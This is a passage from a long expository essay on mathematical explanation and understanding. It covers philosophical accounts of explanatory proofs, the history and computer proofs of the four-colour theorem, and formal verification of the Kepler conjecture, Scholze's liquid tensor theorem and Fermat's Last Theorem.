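Another of his examples, from the mathematician Paul Zeitz, uses a symmetry to show the same contrast. A machine picks a number p at random between 0 and 1. Someone makes a coin whose chance of landing heads is p, and tosses it 2,000 times. The chance of exactly 1,000 heads is 1/2001, and so is the chance of 999, or of none. One can prove this with a page of calculus in which almost everything cancels at the end. Zeitz preferred a different argument, in which the same machine decides each toss by picking another random number, and the toss counts as heads if that number is smaller than p. The machine has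 then picked 2,001 numbers, and the number of heads is the number of later picks below the first. The first pick is equally likely to hold any place in order of size, from 1st to 2,001st, so every number of heads is equally likely.

Some striking facts have no explanation on this view. The decimal expansion of the constant e begins 2.718281828, with the block 1828 twice in a row. Mathematicians regard this as an amusing coincidence. One can derive the digits from a formula for e, but the formula contains no such repetition.

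The proposal makes explanation depend on what people find striking, as the keypad example shows. Suppose a reader is struck by the number 37 rather than by the word "all". Nummela's algebra won't help her much, since 1221 just results from the arithmetic and happens to be a multiple of 37. Another argument would help her more. The number 951159 is 951 thousands plus 159. Since 1,000 is 27 × 37 + 1, each thousand leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 37, so 951159 is divisible by 37 exactly when 951 + 159 is. That sum is 1,110, which is 222 × 5. When a three-digit number has digits in equal steps, adding it to its reversal always gives 222 times the middle digit, and 222 is 6 × 37.

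Lange accepts that different proofs may explain in different contexts. He allows that extraterrestrials who noticed different features than we do ought to count different proofs as explanatory. He denies that this makes explanation subjective, because once the striking feature is fixed, whether a proof explains depends only on whether it uses a similar feature of the set-up.

The weak point in Lange's theory is the word "similar", and he grants that his notions are elastic. Even the table treats the sixteen numbers alike in one sense, since it divides each of them by 37, and the numbers also share the property of being on the list. To exclude such cases, Lange requires the shared property to be natural, meaning a real respect in which the numbers resemble one another. Equal steps look natural and membership of a list doesn't, but much of the theory depends on being able to distinguish natural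 properties from others.

### Whether proofs by induction explain

Philosophers have disagreed about whether proofs by induction, which mathematicians use constantly, explain their theorems. To prove by induction that every whole number from 1 upwards has some property, one shows that 1 has it and that whenever a number k has it, so does k + 1. For example, induction can prove that the numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2. For n = 1, the formula correctly gives 1. If it is right for k, the sum up to k + 1 is k(k + 1)/2 + (k + 1), which equals (k + 1)(k + 2)/2, the formula for k + 1. Kitcher thought that inductive proofs explain their theorems, but Gila Hanna thought that this one doesn't show why the formula holds.

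Lange (2009), in *Why proofs by mathematical induction are generally not explanatory*, tried to replace these intuitions with an argument. He assumed little more than that explanations can't run in a circle. One can prove the same formula by starting from 5, where the sum is 15 and the formula gives 5 × 6/2 = 15. The step up is the same as before. A step down also works, because taking k away from k(k + 1)/2 leaves (k − 1)k/2, the formula for k − 1. Together the two steps reach every positive whole number. If the ordinary proof explains the theorem, the case of 1 helps to explain every other case, including the case of 5. If the proof from 5 explains it, the case of 5 helps to explain the case of 1. That would be a circle, so the proofs can't both explain the theorem. But they differ only in where they start, so it would be arbitrary to say that only one does, and Lange concluded that neither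 does.

Alan Baker (2010), in *Mathematical Induction And Explanation*, replied that the proofs also differ in what he called minimality, because the proof from 5 needs a downward step that ordinary induction doesn't. Philosophers of science already have reasons to care about surplus material. A magician's spell on a spoonful of salt is no part of why the salt dissolved, even though all salt under such a spell dissolves. Baker didn't try to show that inductive proofs explain, since that would take a full theory of explanation. He wanted only to show that Lange's argument rests on more than Lange had admitted, and he seems right about that. But the extra step may not be like the magician's spell, because a proof that starts at 5 needs it to reach the numbers below 5.

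In *Explanation by induction?*, Miguel Hoeltje, Schnieder and Steinberg (2012) identify a more serious gap in Lange's argument. Suppose the case of 1 helps to explain why all numbers have the property. To conclude that it also helps to explain why 5 has it, we need the premise that a general truth explains its own instances. They think the instances explain the general truth instead, just as "Ann and Bob are at home" is true because Ann is at home and Bob is at home. A statement about all numbers resembles a very long "and". Lange has denied that he needs the premise, but they could find no substitute for it. Their own view is that some inductive proofs are recipes for explanations, so that starting at 1 and taking the step four times gives an explanatory proof for the case of 5. John Dougherty (2017), in *What inductive explanations could not be*, dissolves the circle differently, by arguing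 that the two proofs present the same explanation in two ways.

By 2016 Lange had a milder view. The product of any three consecutive numbers is divisible by 6, because at least one of them is even and exactly one is a multiple of 3. An inductive proof of the same fact handles 1 × 2 × 3 separately and then covers all the other products together. Lange now placed inductive proofs like this one somewhere between a full explanation and the sixteen divisions. This is easier to believe than his earlier view, and it makes explanation a matter of degree.

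### Understanding as something people can do

Avigad's account starts with the reader instead and treats understanding as a set of abilities, including the ability to find the proof, and others like it, for oneself. Somebody who has followed Nummela's proof can try the same regrouping on four digits in equal steps, as in 12344321. The result is 1111(10,001a + 1,110d), so these numbers are all divisible by 11 and 101, but no longer always by 37. Somebody who has only checked the table can't do this. Avigad's approach doesn't require deciding which proof is explanatory in itself, and he means it to cover students, experts, computer programs and whole research communities.

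The natural counterexample is a person who has memorized the rule that equal steps give multiples of 37. She can sort six-digit numbers as fast as anyone without knowing why the rule works. For reasons like this, researchers in mathematics education often separate procedural knowledge, the ability to carry out calculations, from conceptual knowledge, and regard abilities as outward signs of understanding. Avigad answers that a rich enough description of the abilities will capture the difference. It does here, because the memorized rule doesn't help her with four-digit numbers. But she could memorize that case too, and no list of tests will be complete. Avigad accepts that talk of understanding a concept is vague and open-ended, and thinks a theory should reflect that.

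Yacin Hamami and Morris give a more exact account in *Understanding in Mathematics*. They hold that a person understands a proof if and only if she has rationally reconstructed the plan behind it. On their account, a plan is a tree of intentions. The intention to prove the theorem is at the top, and it branches into intentions to show smaller claims, until each branch ends in an inference that one can make directly. To reconstruct the plan, the reader has to work out the shape of the tree and reproduce for herself the reasoning by which the author chose each set of branches.

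Their small example is a proof that n² + 3n is even for every whole number n. The author plans to prove this for even n, then for odd n, and then infer it for all n. If n = 2k, the expression is 2(2k² + 3k), and if n = 2k + 1, it is 2(2k² + 5k + 2). A reader who checks both calculations but doesn't notice that the two cases cover all whole numbers has verified every line without understanding the plan.

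Applying this to the keypad gives a result that seems odd at first. The table has about the simplest plan possible, with sixteen branches that each end in a division. Anyone can reconstruct that plan, so anyone can understand the proof completely. Nummela's proof is harder, because the reader has to see why it is a good idea to write the digits as a, a + d and a + 2d. So a person can fully understand a proof and still not understand why its theorem is true. This doesn't refute Hamami and Morris, who set out to explain what it is to understand a proof. They describe such understanding as usually a precondition for understanding why a theorem holds, and the table shows only that it isn't sufficient.

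### Doubts about objective explanation

Resnik and Kushner doubted that any proof is explanatory in itself. As Lange reports their view, calling a proof explanatory only means that it is the kind of proof some audience wants. They added that mathematicians rarely say they are explaining anything. The mathematician David Gale also denied the distinction between proofs that explain and proofs that don't, though he later changed his mind.

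Researchers can check the claim about how mathematicians talk. Mejía Ramos and colleagues describe an earlier study in which some of them helped search the mathematics papers posted to a large online archive in the first eight months of 2009. Mathematicians wrote about explaining mathematics in their papers roughly half as often as physicists wrote about explaining in theirs. So mathematicians do this less often than Steiner implied but more often than Resnik and Kushner suggested.

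Lange answers the general doubt by saying that wanting a proof doesn't make it an explanation. Someone may want to see the sixteen divisions, perhaps because she distrusts algebra, but seeing them won't tell her why all the numbers are multiples of 37. This seems right, and it shows that "explains" means something narrower than "satisfies the audience", though not that this narrower meaning is independent of audiences.

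Other philosophers accept that proofs can explain, but make explanation relative to the reader. Delarivière, Frans and Van Kerkhove hold that a proof explains a theorem to a particular person if it gives her understanding, which depends on her background, her skills and what she wants to know. Nummela's letter would explain nothing to a ten-year-old who can divide but has never learned algebra. Matthew Inglis and Juan Pablo Mejía Ramos think a proof explains to the extent that it helps a reader build a well-organized structure in long-term memory, and that the features Steiner, Kitcher and Lange describe tend to help. Intellectual Mathematics' *Critique of Lange’s theory of explanation* agrees with Lange that brute calculation doesn't explain, but attributes the difference to cognisability, roughly how well a mind can take in the proof.

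These accounts handle the ten-year-old better than Steiner's or Kitcher's do. They also allow for considerable agreement, because people have similar memories and mathematicians have similar training. But they seem to leave out that the divisibility of keypad numbers depends on equal steps whether or not anybody understands it. A good explanation for any reader will have to mention the equal steps or something equivalent.

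### Asking mathematicians to compare proofs

An experiment by Mejía Ramos and colleagues bears on several of these disputes. They had mathematicians compare nine proofs about a cubic equation whose solutions are 1 and 4, and told them not to consider how a particular audience might receive the argument. Each participant judged twenty pairs, for a total of 760 judgements. The researchers then fitted a standard statistical model that gives each proof a score. The difference between two scores determines how often judges should prefer one proof to the other. Equal scores mean half the time, and a difference of 1.7 means about 85% of the time.

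| Argument | What it does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary | Rearranges and factors the equation, in prose | 1.52 |
| One-line | States the factored form | 1.23 |
| Substitution | Puts x = y + 1 and finds that y is 0 or 3 | 1.01 |
| Contradiction | Shows that a third solution would make 1 equal 0 | 0.78 |
| Contrapositive | Shows that the two sides differ if x is neither 1 nor 4 | 0.56 |
| Two-column | Same argument as the elementary proof, in more detail | −0.18 |
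| Taylor series | Uses a technique from calculus | −0.25 |
| Visual | Reshapes a cube into a box | −1.97 |
| Experimental | Has a computer find roots very near 1 and 4 | −2.70 |

Scores from the 16 mathematicians in Auckland and the 22 at Rutgers correlated at 0.91, and scores from pure and applied mathematicians at 0.96. Agreement this high is evidence against the idea that explanation is a matter of personal taste. However, the correlations may slightly overstate the agreement, because the two lowest-scoring arguments may not be proofs at all, and including two items that everyone rejects raises a correlation.

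An earlier survey by Inglis and Andrew Aberdein gives a rough idea of what mathematicians associate with the word. They asked 255 mathematicians to think of a proof they had recently read and rate how well each of 80 adjectives described it. Mathematicians who rated their proof as explanatory also tended to rate it as useful and precise, and not intricate.

The comparison study directly challenges Lange's theory. Nothing about the solutions 1 and 4 seems to stand out, so on his account there should be nothing for a proof to explain beyond showing that the result is true. The mathematicians still made consistent comparisons. Lange could reply that they answered an easier question, such as which proof was clearest, and the gap between the elementary and two-column versions of the same argument gives this reply some support. But the gap is also a difficulty for the view that explaining has nothing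 to do with readers, since the participants were told to ignore the audience and apparently couldn't.

The ranking also conflicts with some old opinions. The proof by contradiction came fourth, although Antoine Arnauld and Pierre Nicole held in the *Port-Royal Logic* (1662) that such proofs compel assent without showing why a thing is so, and many philosophers have agreed. The picture came second to last, although philosophers like to use pictures as examples of proofs that explain. Mejía Ramos and colleagues warn against reading much into these results, because one proof by contradiction and one picture can't represent all the others.

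## The four-colour theorem

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that countries with a shared border get different colours. Each country must be in one piece, and countries that meet only at a point may have the same colour. Francis Guthrie noticed this in 1852 while colouring the counties of England, and the question soon reached Augustus De Morgan, who had taught him mathematics. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976. In *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, Wilson (2016) calls their proof controversial and notes that it made substantial use of a computer. Nummela's algebra can replace the sixteen divisions in the keypad puzzle, but nobody has found a comparable alternative to the computer's work on the four-colour theorem.

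### Kempe's proof

The barrister Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that people could follow. He supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest of them. One can assume that exactly three countries meet at each corner. Euler's formula then implies that the countries have on average 6 − 12/F neighbours, where F is the number of countries, so at least one country has five neighbours or fewer. Kempe removed that country. The remaining map is smaller, so four colours are enough for it, and he only had to put the country back and find a colour for it.

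With three neighbours or fewer, a colour is free. Suppose there are four neighbours, coloured red, blue, green and yellow in clockwise order. The red neighbour and every country reachable from it through only red and green countries form what is now called a Kempe chain. Swapping red and green throughout the chain leaves the colouring valid. If the chain doesn't contain the green neighbour, the swap turns the red neighbour green and frees red. If the chain does contain the green neighbour, it separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one. The blue-yellow chain that starts at the blue neighbour then can't reach the yellow one, so swapping its colours frees blue.

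Five neighbours are harder. Suppose they are red, blue, red, green and yellow in clockwise order. If no blue-green chain joins the blue neighbour to the green one, or no blue-yellow chain joins it to the yellow one, a single swap frees blue. If both chains exist, the blue-green chain separates one red neighbour from the yellow one, and the blue-yellow chain separates the other red neighbour from the green one. Kempe turned the first red neighbour yellow with a red-yellow swap and the second green with a red-green swap, which seemed to free red.

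Each swap works on its own. But the two walls may cross at a blue country, and the red-yellow swap may then recolour some yellow countries in the blue-yellow wall. This opens a gap through which the red-green chain may reach the green neighbour. The second swap then turns that neighbour red. Percy Heawood pointed this out in 1890, after mathematicians had accepted the proof for eleven years.

Kempe's readers were right that the theorem is true but wrong that his two swaps always work. They believed the swaps worked because the argument made sense to them. They could have summarized it, named its main idea and explained the case of four neighbours to a student, so they had much of what this report calls understanding. Much of that understanding was sound. Heawood used the same chains to prove that five colours are always enough, and every correct proof of the four-colour theorem has used them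 since.

### Appel and Haken's method

Where Kempe used a country with five neighbours, the correct proofs use a long list of larger pieces of map, called configurations. The list must be unavoidable, meaning that every map that might be a smallest counterexample contains at least one of the configurations. Each configuration must also be reducible, meaning that no smallest counterexample can contain it. If both conditions hold, there is no smallest counterexample, and therefore no counterexample.

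Mathematicians prove that a list is unavoidable by a method called discharging, which Heinrich Heesch published in 1969. They give each country a charge of 10 × (6 − its number of neighbours), so a country with five neighbours gets 10, one with six gets 0 and one with seven gets −10. Euler's formula implies that the charges add up to 120. Mathematicians then move charge between neighbouring countries by fixed rules. The total stays at 120, so some country must still have a positive charge at the end. They must show that a country can end with a positive charge only close to a configuration on the list.

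A short example shows how this works. In a smallest counterexample every country has at least five neighbours, because Kempe's argument was correct for four or fewer. Suppose that no country with five neighbours borders another with five, or one with six. Each country with five neighbours starts at 10 and gives 2 to each neighbour, which leaves it with 0. Countries with six neighbours receive nothing and stay at 0. A country with seven neighbours starts at −10 and receives at most 6, because no two adjacent countries in the ring around it both have five neighbours. Countries with more neighbours end up further below zero. No country then has a positive charge, which contradicts the total of 120. So every smallest counterexample would contain a country with five neighbours next to one with five or six.

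This gives an unavoidable list of two configurations, but Kempe's swaps cannot reduce them. *A new way to prove configuration reducibility using gauge theory* (2024) reports that early attempts stalled here because their unavoidable lists contained configurations that swaps could not reduce, such as two adjacent pentagons. In 1913 George Birkhoff found the first larger configuration that swaps could reduce, a group of four countries with five neighbours each.

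To test whether a configuration is reducible, a computer program removes it from the map, leaving a ring of countries around a hole. The rest of the map has a four-colouring because it is smaller, but nobody knows how that colours the ring, so the program lists every possible colouring of the ring. It marks those that can be extended into the hole without changes. It then marks every colouring that a Kempe swap can always turn into a marked one, whatever the rest of the map looks like, and repeats this step until it finds no more. If every colouring ends up marked, the configuration is reducible. Like Kempe, the program relies on the fact that a red-green chain can't cross a blue-yellow one, but it avoids his mistake by considering all possible arrangements of the chains afresh after each swap. Some configurations pass only a more general test, in which a smaller piece of map goes into the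 hole first.

Each test is simple but very long. In *Formal Proof* (2008), Georges Gonthier counts about 20 million cases for a ring of 14 countries. Appel and Haken also had to find a list of configurations that passed. Bondecka-Krzykowska describes two procedures that worked together, one to generate them and the other to test them. When a configuration failed, Appel and Haken changed the discharging to avoid it.

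Accounts differ about the size of the first list. *Truth Without Comprehension* (Yu and Jia, 2025) gives 1,936 configurations, while the online encyclopedia article *Four color theorem* gives 1,834 and adds that Appel and Haken later cut the number to 1,482. The tests took over a thousand hours of computer time, and different programs on different computers repeated them. People checked by hand that the list was unavoidable, in a part of the proof that filled more than 400 pages.

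### Doubts about the computer

Critics made three distinct but easily confused complaints: the program might contain a mistake, no person could go through the whole argument, and even a perfect run would not explain why four colours are enough.

Concern about mistakes was reasonable. Within a few years Ulrich Schmidt, at Aachen, found an error in Appel and Haken's procedure, though in the part people had checked by hand. Appel and Haken published a corrected version in 1989. Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to verify the proof themselves, soon gave up, and worked out their own by the same general method. Their proof, published in 1997, needed only 633 configurations, and a computer could check both halves.

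This made the proof much easier to repeat, but Gonthier was still dissatisfied because both proofs combined a text that people could reasonably check with computer code that they could not. He argued that running the code again is weak evidence because it can't detect programmer mistakes, the most common cause of computer error. In 2000 he and his colleagues used the proof assistant Coq to prove that part of the 1997 code was correct. They then had to ask whether they had correctly stated what the code was supposed to do, and concluded that they could only be sure by formalizing the whole proof of the theorem. They finished this in 2005.

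Gonthier wrote a program inside Coq that tests a configuration, and proved that whenever the program returns "true", the configuration is reducible. Coq's logic allows a calculation to serve as a step in a proof, just as one can establish that 2 + 2 = 4 by working it out, so he did not have to write out 20 million cases as 20 million logical steps. The proof for each configuration is a few lines long, though the computer still has to run the test.

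That still left the risk of a statement gap. Gonthier first proved a version about abstract combinatorial structures, whose statement depended on about 5,000 lines of sometimes obscure definitions and arguments. He then added a version about regions of the plane, whose statement depends on about 40 lines of elementary topology and 100 lines of axioms for the real numbers. A mathematician can read these in an afternoon. The second version is probably the most useful thing he did for sceptics, because it leaves so little room for a statement gap.

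People must also trust Coq. Yu and Jia note that in the early 2010s a bug in its kernel briefly allowed it to certify false theorems. But such a bug would matter here only if it affected this proof. The theorem also has several independent computer proofs, and few results in mathematics are now better certified.

### Tymoczko's argument

In a 1979 paper, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians had always expected a proof to be surveyable, meaning that a person can check it from beginning to end. Nobody had checked Appel and Haken's proof this way, and nobody could. Mathematicians accepted that the configurations were reducible on the basis of a computer's output, and they trusted the computer because of its circuits, its programming and its record. Those are empirical reasons, like the ones physicists have for trusting an instrument. Tymoczko concluded that anyone who accepts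 the theorem as proved must accept that part of mathematics rests on something like an experiment. This would mean giving up the traditional view that mathematical knowledge is a priori, or available by reasoning alone.

Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who admire a genius called Simon. Simon proves many results in the ordinary way, then begins to announce others that no one else can check. The Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a form of proof. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer had the same logical form, although people have better evidence that computers are reliable. Others asked at the time how accepting the four-colour proof differed from believing a theorem because John von Neumann said it was true.

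According to Kai-Yee Wong, Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker objected that Tymoczko's reasoning would make typical mathematical proofs empirical too. Someone who multiplies two long numbers on paper, for example, relies on her eyesight, her memory and the written digits staying unchanged. Paul Teller argued in 1980 that surveyability isn't part of what makes something a proof. People need it to find out whether they have a proof, and a computer can extend their ability to do so.

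Tyler Burge gave a more ambitious reply in 1998, distinguishing what justifies a belief from what merely enables a person to have it. A reader needs working eyes to follow a proof of Pythagoras's theorem, but her eyesight is not part of her justification for believing the theorem. Burge held that a computer can similarly enable a belief without being part of its justification. On this view, as Duede and Davey summarize it in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024), Appel and Haken's program "simply automated human forms of mathematical reasoning", so Appel and Haken could know the theorem a priori. Duede and Davey agree, though they doubt that the same holds for the output of modern neural networks. *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity* (2025) also points out that the machine did not search through every colouring of every map, and that people had worked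 out which cases to check and why those were enough.

Burge's reply depends on the program carrying out the intended reasoning, which is what someone worried about bugs doubts. Gonthier's formal proof greatly strengthens the reply because it includes an argument that the test does what it should. Gonthier's readers still have to believe that a physical machine ran properly. Tymoczko seems right that this belief rests on evidence about the world, and Detlefsen and Luker seem right that mathematicians have always relied on such evidence. For example, people did the main work of proving the classification of finite simple groups, and the printed proof runs to about 10,000 journal pages.

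No later work has made the four-colour proof surveyable in Tymoczko's sense. People now have less need to survey it, though, because they can study the program and the argument that it is correct instead of the proof's millions of cases. The proof is also quite small by later standards. Yu and Jia describe a 2016 computer proof about colouring whole numbers with two colours whose certificate took up roughly 200 terabytes.

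### Thurston's claim about the controversy

Some mathematicians doubted the proof, so Thurston's view that the controversy had little to do with doubt about the theorem or the proof is only partly right as history. When Haken's son Armin lectured on the proof at Berkeley, the audience split by age. Those over forty couldn't believe that a proof by computer was correct, and those under forty couldn't believe a proof that relied on 700 pages of hand calculation. Robertson and his colleagues also had doubts, and complained that as far as they knew no one had verified even the hand-checked part in full.

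Other critics raised objections that Thurston's account would predict and that would remain even if the program were perfect. Frank Bonsall argued in 1982 that personal understanding is the essential element of a proof, and that nobody can have it when part of the argument is hidden in a box. Paul Halmos complained in 1990 that the proof in effect relied on an oracle and that he had learned little from it.

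Gonthier's work tests Thurston's claim better than any count of quotations. If people had objected mainly because they doubted the proof, their dissatisfaction should have faded after 2005. Much of the argument about reliability did fade, but the search for another proof continued. The graph theorist Carsten Thomassen, who helped produce a new computer proof in 2026, has no reason to doubt the theorem. He still told Quanta Magazine, for *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026), "What I would like is a proof without the use of a computer."

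### Proofs since 2005

The plan of the proof is fairly easy to understand, in Hamami and Morris's sense. A reader can follow why discharging must leave a positive charge somewhere, why swaps preserve a colouring, and why the two halves together imply the theorem. But she doesn't learn why there is a finite list of configurations that is both unavoidable and reducible. Each configuration passes a separate reducibility test, much as each keypad number passed a separate divisibility test. A large configuration inside a fairly short ring is very likely to be reducible. This gives a partial reason to expect such a list, and it encouraged Appel and Haken to keep looking, but it is only an argument about likelihood. Thomas, who had published a proof of the theorem a year earlier, wrote in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* (1998) that the result was "not yet fully understood".

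Later proofs have used longer lists, not shorter ones. John Steinberger showed in 2010 that the simpler test of reducibility, with nothing placed in the hole, is enough by itself, but he needed 2,822 configurations. The proof that Thomassen worked on appeared in March 2026 and needs 8,202. Its authors, Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues (2026), in *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations*, wanted to prove something stronger. Earlier proofs guarantee only one place where a map can be reduced. The new theorem guarantees that the number of such places, all separate from one another, grows in proportion to the size of the map. (Some of them may be short loops of countries that divide the map, which earlier proofs also knew how to handle.)

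| Year | Proof | Configurations | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Appel and Haken | 1,834 or 1,936, later 1,482 | The first accepted proof that has lasted |
| 1997 | Robertson and colleagues | 633 | A shorter list, with both halves checked by computer |
| 2005 | Gonthier | 633 | A formal proof |
| 2010 | Steinberger | 2,822 | Only the simpler test of reducibility |
| 2026 | Inoue and colleagues | 8,202 | Many separate places to reduce any large map |

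A football helps show why this was hard. Its surface is a map of twelve pentagons and twenty hexagons, and much larger maps can also be made from exactly twelve pentagons and many more hexagons. The pentagons hold all the charge. Earlier proofs looked for reducible configurations near positive charge, so they provided none for the large areas of hexagons far from any pentagon. Inoue and colleagues found configurations that work in those areas too.

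The new theorem helps explain why the method works. It shows that reducible pieces can be found nearly everywhere in a map, which makes the method's success look less like an accident. It doesn't explain why any particular one of the 8,202 configurations is reducible, and the paper says that no person needs to look at them. The computer also handles more than 2¹⁰⁰ possible neighbourhoods by sorting them into groups, which takes a couple of hours on a machine with 256 processor cores.

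Inoue and colleagues say they use a computer only where the code for checking the cases is easier to understand than a check by hand. They want people to read and verify everything except the running of the programs. They have no formal proof because the calculation is so large that they needed a fast language, C++. To verify the programs in a proof assistant, they would first need an accepted formal account of that language. They also used Google's AI model Gemini to check the work, but note that this guarantees nothing. For now, readers can learn more about maps from the 2026 proof than from Gonthier's, but its certification is weaker.

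It also gives a faster way to colour maps. The number of steps in the 1997 method grows with the square of n, the number of countries, so a map ten times larger takes about a hundred times as many steps. The new method reduces many configurations at once and takes about n log n steps. In October 2026 the same six researchers brought this down to a constant multiple of n in *Four-Coloring Planar Graphs in Linear Time*. No method can have a slower growth rate in general, because it has to colour every country. Flat areas also occur in large maps on other surfaces, such as a doughnut, and the team is now trying to prove colouring theorems for those surfaces.

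Mathematicians have therefore learned a good deal from a method many of them disliked. Discharging became a standard tool in graph theory, the study of networks of points and lines. Even the formal proof produced new mathematics. Gonthier had started it largely to see what Coq could do, but having to state every step made him look for symmetries and simplifications that would reduce the labour. He found what he believes is a new definition of a planar map, using only permutations of a finite set instead of geometry. The reducibility tests, which had caused most of the distrust, took a few months of part-time work to formalize, compared with a few years for the facts about maps that earlier authors had taken from pictures or common knowledge.

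## Human proofs rewritten for computer checking: Kepler, Scholze and Fermat

Formal proofs of the Kepler conjecture, a theorem by Peter Scholze and Fermat's Last Theorem followed Gonthier's work on the four-colour theorem. Mathematicians already had a proof in each case, so formalizing it could make them surer of it or help them understand it better. The Kepler and Scholze projects did both. The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which an AI system wrote in August 2026, was by far the largest of the three but did very little of either.

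### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than a grocer's stack of oranges, which fills about 74% of it. Thomas Hales completed a proof in 1998 with his student Samuel Ferguson. Hales showed that it is enough to study finite clusters of balls around a central one, and that a denser packing would have to contain one of about 5,000 kinds of cluster. A computer then ruled these out by solving about 100,000 linear programs, which are problems of finding how large a quantity can get under linear constraints.

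Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture had 250 pages of text and 3 gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to twelve referees. In 2003, after four years, their leader Gábor Fejes Tóth reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. An editor told Hales that the referees never would, because they had "run out of energy to devote to the problem". In 2005, the journal published the part written for people.

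The referees had reached the limit of what people can check without finding a serious error, so Hales decided to have a computer check everything. He started a project called Flyspeck in 2003, expected it to take twenty years, and finished in 2014 with a team of about twenty. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, puts the labour at about 20 work-years and the result at about 500,000 lines. One group of inequalities took around 5,000 hours of processor time. The team classified the clusters in one proof assistant, Isabelle, and did most of the rest in another, HOL Light. They had to translate the statement of the Isabelle result by hand, which left room for a small statement gap between the two systems.

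Flyspeck removed nearly all of the referees' remaining doubt. It also improved the proof, mostly before anyone wrote the final code. Hales reorganized the argument into a book-length plan for the formal proof, using a simpler way of dividing up space that he adapted from Christian Marchal. He and his colleagues also published a list of errors they had found in the original. The reorganized methods let him prove a 1969 conjecture that if every ball in a packing touches twelve others, the balls lie in flat hexagonal layers.

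But a computer still eliminates the clusters one at a time, so a reader learns little more than in 1998 about why no packing is denser than the usual stack of oranges. This may not trouble Hales, who says he values mathematics for its consistency and its reliability in support of science and civilization.

### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

Scholze, the number theorist who claimed to have found a gap in Mochizuki's proof, had doubts about a proof of his own. Since 2018 he and Dustin Clausen had been developing a replacement for topological spaces, which are the standard way to describe sets whose points can be near one another but are awkward for algebra. For example, one copy of the real numbers can have the usual notion of closeness, while another treats every number as isolated from all the others. The map that sends each number in the isolated copy to itself in the usual copy is continuous,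 never sends two numbers to the same place, and reaches every number. In algebra such a map would normally show that the two objects are essentially the same, but these two are not. Scholze and Clausen's condensed sets avoid the problem by recording the difference between the two copies as an object in its own right.

Condensed sets worked well for other number systems, but it was unclear whether they could handle analysis over the real numbers. In *Liquid tensor experiment*, Scholze wrote that the whole hope of using them in real analysis "stands or falls" with a theorem about what he and Clausen call liquid vector spaces. The theorem is that certain groups, which would record unwanted ways of gluing two objects together, are all zero. Scholze challenged people to formalize the proof.

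Scholze wanted the proof checked by computer because he had spent much of 2019 obsessed with it and thought that nobody else had dared to look at the details. Study groups around the world had worked through the theory but stopped just before this proof. People would use the theorem as a black box, so a mistake could go unnoticed. He also knew that he could be persuasive when he was wrong. He had twice received full marks for an incorrect solution in olympiad selection exams, and had later convinced top mathematicians of a proof with a fatal mistake. He considered the theorem so important that being 99.9% sure was not enough. *The Liquid Tensor Experiment* (Corfield, 2020) quotes him calling a central step the most logically involved statement he had ever proved. It contains many constants, which have to be chosen in exactly the right order.

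Johan Commelin, who led the work, needed some persuading. He told Quanta Magazine (2021) that he had imagined spending two years on the project and then hearing other mathematicians say they already knew the result because Scholze had proved it. He asked Scholze to say publicly that the work mattered, and Scholze posted the challenge on Kevin Buzzard's blog on 5 December 2020. Lee (2026) records in *(auto)formalization, but why* that at least twenty people contributed.

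The team began with a blueprint, which set out the proof in ordinary mathematical prose as small lemmas, each linked to a statement in Lean. A chart showed which lemmas depended on which, so a volunteer could work on one without learning the rest of the proof. Scholze answered questions. By the end of May 2021 the team had verified the part he was worried about.

The remaining work took another year, largely because Lean's library lacked the necessary background. The Lean community explains that the team needed a general theory of derived functors, a basic tool of modern algebra, just to state the theorem. The team finished on 14 July 2022. The final statement takes only a few lines of Lean but depends on many definitions, so the team also wrote test files that prove expected facts about the main ones.

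In a follow-up post in June 2021, Scholze said that his proof was correct apart from the usual small imprecisions, one of which had worried him for a day. The proof measures the size of certain objects by a greatest lower bound, and it had relied on some object reaching this bound. This does not always happen. For example, the numbers 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on have greatest lower bound 0, but none of them is 0. Small changes fixed the problem. Scholze thought an ordinary reader would probably have missed it, and it was the kind of slip he had asked for a formal check to catch.

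Scholze also described what he had learned from the formalization. His proof used a device for breaking a group into simpler pieces, and the only known proof that such a device exists relied on stable homotopy theory, a remote and difficult subject. To avoid formalizing that subject, the team wrote down only the properties of the device that Scholze's proof used. Commelin then noticed that a simple, explicit construction has all of those properties. Mathematicians can now prove the theorem without stable homotopy theory, and they have a new tool to use elsewhere.

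Scholze also learned why the proof works, which he said he had not understood when he wrote the challenge. The theorem measures size in an unusual way that produces non-convex shapes. A shape is non-convex if the straight line between some two of its points goes outside it, and such shapes are hard to work with. For example, the points (x, y) in the plane for which √|x| + √|y| is at most 1 form a star with inward-curving sides. The star contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not the point halfway between them, since √½ + √½ is about 1.41. At one stage the proof switches from the real numbers to a more arithmetical system, and Scholze hadn't known why it had to. Then he saw the team formalize a good deal of convex geometry to prove Gordan's lemma, a standard fact about whole-number points in a cone that they needed for the proof. He realized that the main step of his proof turns a non-convex problem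 about real numbers into a convex problem about whole numbers.

This is Scholze's own account, and few projects have the proof's author answering questions every week, but the gains he describes are specific. He could now say why the theorem holds, and he knew that one of its apparent ingredients was unnecessary. He also thought Lean had helped people follow the proof. When he was looking for the argument, he could not keep all its objects in his head at once. Lean always displays the current goal, so Commelin could work through the proof while seeing only a step or two ahead.

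### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Kevin Buzzard, of Imperial College London, began a human project to formalize a proof in 2024, with a five-year grant of about £1 million. He promised only to reduce the theorem to results known by the 1980s. In August 2026 an unreleased Anthropic model formalized an entire proof in eleven days, and the company announced it on 4 September.

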